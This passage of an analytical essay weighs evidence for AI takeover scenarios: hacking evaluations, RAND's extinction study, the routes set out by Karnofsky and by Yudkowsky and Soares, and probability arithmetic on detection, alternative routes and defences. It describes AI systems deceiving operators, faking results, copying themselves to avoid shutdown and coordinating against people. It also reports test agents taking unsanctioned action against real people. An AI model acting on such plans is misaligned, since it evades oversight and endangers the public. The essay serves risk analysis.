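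The people used the same robot, so its wheels and sensors can't explain the gap. The models had trouble moving through the office and understanding what people there expected. The task required no manual skill, which a robot would need to do laboratory work or repair a machine. The test used models from 2025, so its results are weak evidence of how well the newest ones would do.

An AI system can do better when it directs existing equipment, as GPT-5 did in Ginkgo's automated laboratory, but people had built that laboratory and still loaded it. No AI system seems to have set up a working laboratory or factory from nothing.

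The digital parts of the routes are now much further along than the physical parts, and no one has yet built a molecular factory. In 2022, a machine taking over a company's network by itself was still mostly hypothetical. By the end of 2026, AI systems had done it repeatedly in simulation and had entered some real systems.

Part of the reason is probably that some skills are easier to practise than others. A model can attack a simulated network thousands of times, and a program can check immediately whether each attack succeeded. If a physical attempt fails, somebody has to clean the equipment and buy new materials, and it may take days to find out what went wrong. The difficulty of practice also explains why judgement lags behind programming, even though both happen on a computer. Progress has been fastest where attempts take little time and money and success is easy to check, and many steps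 in a takeover don't meet either condition.

A defender can reply that computers already direct most of the world's physical work. A machine that controlled enough digital systems could get many ordinary goods by sending instructions to factories and workers, without owning a robot. But it would have to hide the purpose of the goods and work out how to make anything that factories don't yet produce.

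### Joining the steps together against resistance

Passing every test would still not amount to a takeover, because each test starts with things that an earlier step would have had to provide. AISI gave its models access to the network, and Anthropic gave its AI shopkeeper a shop and some customers. An agent carrying out a real plan would have to get these things itself, in a form that the next step could use.

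Carrying out one step can also make another harder. An investigator tracing a stolen payment may find the person the AI hired, and suppliers may check their orders more carefully after a break-in. An AI might be good at every step and still be unable to do them all unnoticed.

Resistance changes what a success rate means. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt alerts the defenders with probability c. If the agent can keep trying until the defenders stop it, its chance of eventually succeeding is

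p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × c).

The table uses the success rates of the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. The detection rates are invented for illustration.

| Chance that a failed attempt alerts the defenders | Eventual success if p is 30% | Eventual success if p is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 81% | 94% |
| 50% | 46% | 75% |
| 100% | 30% | 60% |

An agent that fails most of the time will still succeed eventually if there are no defenders, but it gets only one attempt if every failure gives it away. AISI's exercises measured p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, on networks where nobody was watching, so they provide almost no evidence about c, the chance that a failure gives the agent away. The formula also leaves out successful attempts that somebody notices afterwards, which would matter to a real attacker.

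One accident offers a little evidence about detection. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems during a routine test. They found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. This shows that people can stop such agents once they notice them, at least when they control the computers the agents run on, but not how soon they would notice an agent that was better at hiding.

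A test network stays the same from one run to the next, but real defenders learn from attacks. A company that survives one can repair the weakness and warn others, and AI may help it find the next weakness before attackers do. But the NCSC's advice to fix weaknesses within hours, not days, suggests that many organisations are far from doing so. No responsible researcher could run a trial of the whole contest between attackers and defenders, so nobody can find out in advance how it would go.

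### What a failed attempt rules out

A failed test shows only that the model didn't succeed with the time, tools and money it had. The gaps in this record therefore don't establish limits on what AI systems can do, though sceptics sometimes treat them as if they did. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the spending limit on each attempt.

Over the past two years, AI models have completed many tasks that earlier models failed. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises in single hacking skills, and a year later Mythos Preview completed 73 per cent of them. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to solve it, but two other models from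 the same company did so within the year.

AISI also underestimated the general trend. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI warns that such a curve is neither a forecast nor a law, and it covers a narrow set of tasks. Still, a limit for 2026 based on the failures of 2025 would have been too low.

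The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The findings are a sound lower bound on what the models can do, because the models actually did what AISI credits them with.

A failure is evidence about later systems only if they will share its cause. GPT-5.6 Sol failed because it lacked skill, and its successors were more skilled. Similarly, if a robot drops a cup because its controller misjudged the distance, a better controller can fix the problem. But a more capable system would still have to wait for a slow chemical reaction or find another method, and it could not make a physically impossible machine work.

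## Scenario studies and the reply that only one route has to work

An AI system might be able to carry out each step of a takeover separately but fail to combine the steps. Several writers have therefore tried to trace whole routes to takeover. They reach different conclusions, partly because they allow the attacker different tools and disagree about what counts as winning.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three ways in which humanity could lose. Everyone could die. Civilisation could collapse and never recover, even if some people survived. Or people could live on, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose any real influence over the future. A route to one of these outcomes need not lead to the others. In a typical route, as they describe it, an AI does something dangerous, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, and people can't recover.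 Each of these transitions needs its own evidence, so proving that AI could cause a terrible disaster would not prove that it could cause extinction.

### RAND's study of extinction

The research institute RAND studied only the first of these outcomes in "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2025). A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician asked whether an AI that tried to kill every human could succeed, but not whether any AI would try. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out.

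A vivid story isn't enough to refute this hypothesis, because the word "conclusively" means that a described route counts only if it really would kill everyone. The team therefore had to estimate what each route would do to the world's population.

It examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. Nuclear war looked least likely to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer writes, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. There are not enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

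The team was less sure about disease. An illness that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Isolated communities would also cut themselves off, so the AI would have to find another way to reach them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could neither determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

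Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat that might refute its own hypothesis. According to The Sociable, the report also says it is unclear how AI would help cause it. As with Drexler's calculations, the physics is much better evidence that the outcome is possible than that an AI could bring it about.

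Vermeer's team also listed four things an AI would need for any of these routes: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. The last requirement is a problem because the plan would kill the people who run the power stations and data centres. The team thinks this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died, unless something else could maintain it.

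Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction. He writes that an AI that lacked any of the four would fail, but that someone might plausibly build one that had them all, perhaps unintentionally.

A capable attacker might combine methods, according to a passage of the report quoted in The Sociable. The report adds that a population reduced by one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. Two disasters that each killed 99 per cent of people would together kill 99.99 per cent if surviving the first didn't change a person's odds of surviving the second. But the remote communities that escaped the first would often be the ones best placed to escape the second. The combination is still worse than either disaster alone, so ruling out each route separately doesn't rule out a combination of them.

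The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). The group objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to these three methods. It also thinks RAND set the bar for the attacker much too high, since conquerors seldom kill everyone and usually just show enough strength to make the rest give up. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 7,800 Dutch inhabitants.

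The second objection is good, but the example makes conquest look too easy. A German army had already invaded the Netherlands, so the Dutch knew what would follow if they fought on, and the death count leaves out everyone who died elsewhere in the invasion. The occupation ended five years later because other countries had kept fighting. To gain lasting control, an AI would have to make all the major powers surrender, or deceive them long enough that they never fought.

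If an AI gained control, RAND's fourth requirement would become much easier to meet, because the AI could order people to keep the power stations running while it built machines to take over their work. The Observatory adds that an AI firmly in control could take as long as it liked over any other goal, including human extinction. RAND's doubts about killing everyone are therefore weak evidence against a takeover, though they are better evidence against an AI that attacks first and hopes to manage without people afterwards.

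### Routes that assume less

Yudkowsky's 2022 route assumes a superintelligence that can invent a molecular factory. Other writers have tried to show that humanity could lose without the superintelligence, the factory, or both.

Holden Karnofsky drops the superintelligence in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), one of the articles that *A Critique of AI Takeover Scenarios* later took issue with. He supposes that AI systems are about as capable as people who work remotely from a computer, and argues that they could win by numbers. Training a system takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Using a published set of estimates, he puts the training at 10^30 operations and one running copy at 10^14 operations a second. The computing that went into the training could therefore run copies for

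10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 317 million years of work. Whoever trained the system could use the same computers to run some 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

The result depends heavily on the computing power needed to run a copy, which Karnofsky set at a tenth of his source's central estimate. Using the central estimate would give about 30 million copies, still far more than the staff of any company. He notes that using the central estimates for both training and running would give a higher figure than his. Either way, he expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

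Karnofsky expects people to create most of these systems themselves, since the systems' work would be profitable. The systems would mostly behave well until they saw a chance to act together, much as a discontented population may avoid hopeless uprisings and wait for one that could succeed. They would need a place where people couldn't switch them off, so they might persuade human allies to rent property and servers, or fake their results so that a company believed they were still working for it. Even if people kept AI scarce, Karnofsky thinks one system could start the same process by breaking into enough servers and copying itself.

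Most of these early steps resemble things that people already do, which makes them easier to believe than a molecular factory. But Karnofsky asks his readers to suppose from the start that the systems coordinate against humanity. His route therefore avoids a doubtful invention but still depends on a doubtful assumption, that millions of systems could wait for the right moment without giving the plan away. He presents his account of how they might avoid shutdown as speculation, and he mainly argues that nobody should count on any one way of stopping them.

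A thought experiment from 2023 describes a superintelligence that can't invent fundamentally new technology, improve itself or control minds. It is loose on the internet, thinks much faster than people and can copy itself. It has to follow a deliberately simple plan: get money, hire people, prevent any rival superintelligence from appearing, gather power until it can take control, automate the infrastructure and kill everyone. Its author, who expects humanity to lose such a conflict, put the scenario to his Twitter followers in a series of polls.

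The followers objected most to the step about rivals. About 49 per cent thought it would probably fail, and 44 per cent thought it would probably work. The author agreed that this was the hard part and that he had rather sneaked it into the list. Other superintelligences may fight back, but if the AI can prevent them, it can take its time over the other steps. The thought experiment therefore doesn't require a molecular factory, but it does require a kind of monopoly, and its author gives no simple way to get one.

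Yudkowsky and Soares tell a more detailed story in their 2025 book. Kraus (2025) summarises it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. An AI called Sable escapes from its developer's control by stealing a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Only after that, it improves itself into a true superintelligence, invents microscopic self-copying factories and covers the planet with power plants. Sable gains the upper hand before it has these molecular machines, so a reader who thinks they are impossible could reject the last part of the story and still worry about the first.

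Kraus thinks the story makes other things too easy. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and face no meaningful regulation. Intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects AI during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus finds it implausible that the world would have changed so little by the time such a system existed.

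| Route | What it does without | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2022 route | Help from other AI systems | A molecular factory, built in secret |
| Karnofsky | Superintelligence | A vast number of systems that coordinate against people |
| The 2023 thought experiment | New technology and self-improvement | No rival superintelligence, and no effective shutdown |
| Sable's story | Molecular machines in the early stages | Weak safeguards and slow suspicion |

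Each later route removes an assumption that sceptics find hard to accept but relies more heavily on another. If the routes are alternatives, a sceptic has to do more than challenge the weakest assumption in one of them.

### Counting routes

This leads to the many-routes reply, which is that refuting one route does not matter because a superintelligence needs only one that works. The logic is correct. A prisoner in a room with ten doors can get out if any one of them is unlocked, but how much the extra doors help him depends on what other obstacles he must pass to reach the street.

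Engineers draw such problems as fault trees, diagrams that show how separate failures combine into a disaster. An "or" joins alternatives, such as the ten doors, while an "and" joins things that must all happen, such as the steps of one route. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) applies fault trees to superintelligence, including the human decisions that lead to it and the measures that might prevent the catastrophe. Its diagram is useful even without numbers, but adding them lets anyone calculate the total risk. The numbers below are invented and show only how the calculation works.

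Suppose there are n routes, each with an independent probability p of working. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In its strongest form, the many-routes reply is that routes that are unconvincing individually can together pose a serious danger. If ten independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 65 per cent.

Now suppose that all ten doors open onto a yard with a single gate. The gate is unlocked 20 per cent of the time, and each door is unlocked half the time. Any particular door still gives the prisoner a 10 per cent chance of reaching the street, exactly as before. But the chance that at least one door does so is only

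0.2 × (1 − 0.5^10),

or about 20 per cent. More doors can't raise it any further.

| Number of routes, each with a 10% chance | Independent routes | Routes with a shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |
| 50 | 99% | 20% |

Someone who looks at one route at a time can't tell which column applies. She would have to know why the routes might fail, especially whether the same problem would stop them all.

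The figure of 65 per cent is the chance that at least one of the ten routes works, not the attacker's chance of success. If the prisoner can't tell which door is unlocked, and a guard comes as soon as he tries one, his chance is still 10 per cent. With three tries before the guard arrives, it is 27 per cent. It reaches 65 per cent only if he can try every door or can see which one will open. A superintelligence would presumably be much better than people at recognising a good plan, so its chance would be higher than 10 per cent. But the many-routes reply depends on that ability, or on failed attempts being harmless, as well as on the number of routes.

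Similar arithmetic applies to the steps within a route. If a route has ten independent steps that each work 90 per cent of the time, the whole route works 35 per cent of the time. But a capable agent can try another way when a step fails. If it has two independent ways to do each step, and each way works 90 per cent of the time, the step fails 1 per cent of the time and the whole route works 90 per cent of the time. Having two complete routes helps less, because if each works 35 per cent of the time, at least one of them works 58 per cent of the time. Sceptics who multiply the probabilities in a published story can therefore badly underestimate an agent that changes its plan as it goes.

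A second way of doing a step helps less when the same problem can block both ways. For example, a bank might freeze the account that the agent was going to use for either purchase. If half of the failures at each step have a shared cause like this, the route works 58 per cent of the time instead of 90.

Shared causes of success or failure make alternative routes less valuable, but they can make a chain of steps more likely to succeed. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the agent is very competent. If it is, each step works 98 per cent of the time; otherwise, each works 58 per cent of the time. The average is 90 per cent a step, but the chance that all ten work is 65 per cent, compared with 35 per cent if the steps were independent. The chance is higher because a competent agent tends to succeed at every step, so early successes are good evidence that later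 steps will work too.

The 2023 polls show the same effect in people's opinions. For each of the last five steps, about 30 per cent of respondents expected the step to fail. If people had doubted each step independently, only about 17 per cent would have accepted all five. Yet 34 per cent thought the AI was favoured to complete the whole plan. The author concluded that mostly the same people had doubted every step, and that they were rejecting a general idea about what a superintelligence could do, which arguing about a single step would not have addressed.

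### What the routes have in common

Nobody has measured how strongly real takeover routes depend on one another, but some shared needs are easy to identify. Unless a superintelligence has robots that can do every necessary job, it needs people to mine its fuel, repair its power lines and make its chips, and other people to feed those workers.

Critics who stress supply lines argue that takeover stories assume a superintelligence can easily solve supply problems. Modern industry depends on a huge number of deliveries, and even fairly small disruptions can stop a factory. A war or a plague would cause large disruptions, so the attacker would damage its own supplies if it started one before it could replace them. If the critics are right, the attacker has much more to lose, and people have a better chance of controlling it or making a deal with it.

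One researcher came to a similar view after asking how many techniques someone would have to forbid before an AI takeover became much less likely. He had once treated molecular machines as just an illustration, but on reflection he found them rather central to many takeover stories, because near-term robots are nowhere near able to maintain a civilisation. Without molecular machines or superhuman persuasion, an AI would have to gain military, political or economic power. He thought blocking a couple of the easier routes might give people useful extra time.

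In the discussion that followed, one reader joked that the list could be very short if its items were broad enough, such as a ban on the AI doing anything at all. The number of routes likewise depends on how broadly each one is defined. "Hire people" could be one route or a thousand, depending on whether a different city or job makes it a different route. A writer can add routes indefinitely by varying small details, but the calculation for independent routes applies only if they could fail for separate reasons. Trying to bribe ten technicians instead of one to use the same untested method improves the odds that one will agree, but not the odds that the method works.

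Defenders reasonably reply that the need for human workers lasts only until machines can replace them, and people are already trying to build such machines. Karnofsky imagines AI systems that spread through the economy because companies want them there, including systems that operate robots and weapons. In that world, the attacker would start with many of the things that critics say it lacks. The shared need for workers would delay a takeover without ruling it out. But a delay of years could matter a great deal, because most of these stories depend on people failing to react in time.

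RAND's four requirements are another attempt to find conditions that all routes share, which makes them more useful than its verdicts on particular weapons. But RAND derived them from only three routes, all involving deliberate extinction. The first requirement, an aim to kill everyone, is clearly not universal. Hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon, though presumably few of them meant to, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI could cause a catastrophe without any hostile intention. The need to affect the physical world looks more general, since a program that changed nothing outside its own computer could not win a war.

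### Whether anyone could refute the claim

A weakness of the many-routes reply is that it is very hard to refute, because the route that works could be one that no human has thought of. If a critic examines ten routes and finds a flaw in each, a defender can always suggest that a superintelligence would find an eleventh.

The Observatory similarly concedes that calculations would do little to prove or disprove a scenario in which AI gains control through deception and hired help, and calls this an "inherently frustrating" property of the subject. Kraus says that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle whether a hostile AI would win, and perhaps cannot. He doesn't treat this as a victory for the sceptics, because if nobody can settle the question, a hostile AI might still win.

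The question is hard to settle partly because one success would prove that a working route exists, but no list of failures would prove that there is none. RAND's hypothesis has the opposite form, so one sound scenario would refute it, but no number of unsound ones could confirm it. Rejecting scenarios one at a time therefore can't resolve the dispute for either side.

Failed examples can still count as evidence, and how much they count depends on why they failed. In the yard example, suppose critics show that three of the ten routes would not work.

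| What links the routes | Chance of a working route before | Chance after three have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; they are independent | 65% | 52% |
| A shared condition, and nobody knows why the three failed | 20% | 3% |
| A shared condition, but each of the three failed for a reason of its own | 20% | 20% |
| A shared condition, which turns out not to hold | 20% | 0% |

In the second row, the failures make it much more likely that a shared obstacle blocks every route. In the third, critics have found three flaws that each affect only one route, which is no evidence of a shared obstacle. So a defender can reasonably dismiss the discovery that one molecule would fall apart, but not evidence that any hidden project of the necessary size would soon attract attention, because that would count against nearly every secret route.

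A defender could make the claim easier to test by naming the conditions she thinks every route needs and saying what evidence would persuade her that one of them doesn't hold. If she says a superintelligence could get round any condition, only its actual defeat would count as evidence against her. She might still be right, but her confidence would rest on her view of intelligence rather than on the published routes.

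### Predicting a winner without predicting the moves

Defenders reply that they don't need to know the route, which was also the point of Yudkowsky's drive to the airport. A beginner playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can be sure she will lose even though she can't predict its moves. In a passage that Kraus quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalry could not have predicted the weapons that would kill them. On this view, it is unreasonable to demand the exact plan, because a planner that humans could fully predict would be no smarter than they are.

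The comparisons with Stockfish and a modern army are a good answer to anyone who says that an AI can't win unless somebody can explain how. But Stockfish and the army both have more than intelligence on their side. Stockfish starts each game with the same pieces as its opponent, and it has an enormous record of victories. If it started with only its king, it could never checkmate its opponent, however well it played. The modern army brings tanks, fuel and ammunition made in modern factories. A modern officer sent back to 1825 with only her knowledge would probably lose to the regiment if she had to fight it that day, though she might do very well if she had twenty years and a friendly government.

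Another defender compares civilisation to a messaging program with 100,000 lines of code. A security expert may be confident that the program has a serious flaw without being able to find it. Similarly, he thinks there is some way to kill all humans, though he can't describe it in detail. The expert's confidence is reasonable because people have examined thousands of programs of that size and usually found flaws, but there is no similar record of superintelligences attacking civilisations.

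The record of people trying to exploit society's weaknesses is puzzling for both sides. The 2023 thought experiment presents the modern world as extremely vulnerable, and its author wonders why people don't exploit this far more often. He suggests that few people have the skill, large plots are hard to coordinate, one person can attend to only so much, and failure brings severe retaliation while success brings rather little reward. An AI that could copy itself might escape the first three limits. A reader replied that a theory which predicts much more destruction than anyone observes is missing something major, and that people should be careful about drawing conclusions from it. Someone who thinks only about how to attack society may not see some of what protects it.

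### Defences that people can describe

People can describe defences as easily as attacks. Kraus reads the story of Sable as a list of chances to stop the AI. Its makers could have been more careful when it began to think in a language they couldn't interpret. Better security could have kept it from stealing a copy of itself, and laboratories could have made it harder to start a pandemic. Cheap, fast AI systems could also read everything a more capable system writes and look for signs of a plot.

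The argument that a superintelligence could carry out a takeover plan that humans can describe also implies that defenders with a superintelligence on their side could watch every system and switch off the first one that misbehaved, or do something better. As with the two enemy superintelligences that each had a plan to defeat the other, the argument favours neither side unless there is a reason why attackers would benefit from intelligence more than defenders would.

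Repeating that the attacker needs only one route doesn't help either, because the defenders need to stop only one step of the route it chooses. If they have an independent 20 per cent chance of stopping each of ten steps, the attacker succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. The argument needs a real difference between the two sides, and there are several possible differences.

One answer is that defenders may have no capable AI they can trust. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online material for their book that people would not know how to steer any of these systems, so the systems might cooperate with each other and leave humans out. Karnofsky replies similarly to those who expect a balance of power among many AI systems. If the systems all want something different from what people want, he says, only their total numbers and resources matter. Kraus answers that steering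 them may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and that imperfect steering may be enough to prevent a conspiracy on that scale.

Neither Kraus nor Karnofsky puts numbers on this, but a simple calculation shows that their disagreement depends on whether the AI systems choose independently. Suppose a plot involves 300 systems, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it to people. The plot then has only about a 5 per cent chance of staying secret. If the 300 are copies of a single system, however, they may all make the same choice, which would raise that chance to 99 per cent. Karnofsky's route relies on enormous numbers of copies, so it may face less risk of betrayal than a human conspiracy of the same size. For the same reason, defenders would be safer with several different kinds of AI than with many copies of one.

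Time could also favour the attacker, because people can defeat one hostile system and meet another the next year, whereas a permanent takeover has to happen only once. A 1 per cent chance of losing each year would add up to a 63 per cent chance of losing within a century. But this assumes that defenders never improve. If they halved the yearly risk every ten years, the total would stay below about 19 per cent, however many years passed. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, which may widen or narrow. They warn that a widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed, since the existing safeguards may have been stronger than necessary.

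The remaining candidate is that people may not use the defences they have. The 2023 thought experiment confidently predicts that they wouldn't shut down a superintelligence even if they knew it was gathering power. Some would profit from it, others would deny the danger, and the AI would join the debate. By the time people agreed to shut it down, it might be running on too many computers for anyone to find them all. Kraus thinks AI could cause visible disruption before superintelligence arrives, and that greater public alarm could then lead governments to act. But he adds that no one yet knows how the world will have changed by then. Whether people would use their defences depends on how governments and companies behave, so describing cleverer attacks or defences would not settle it.
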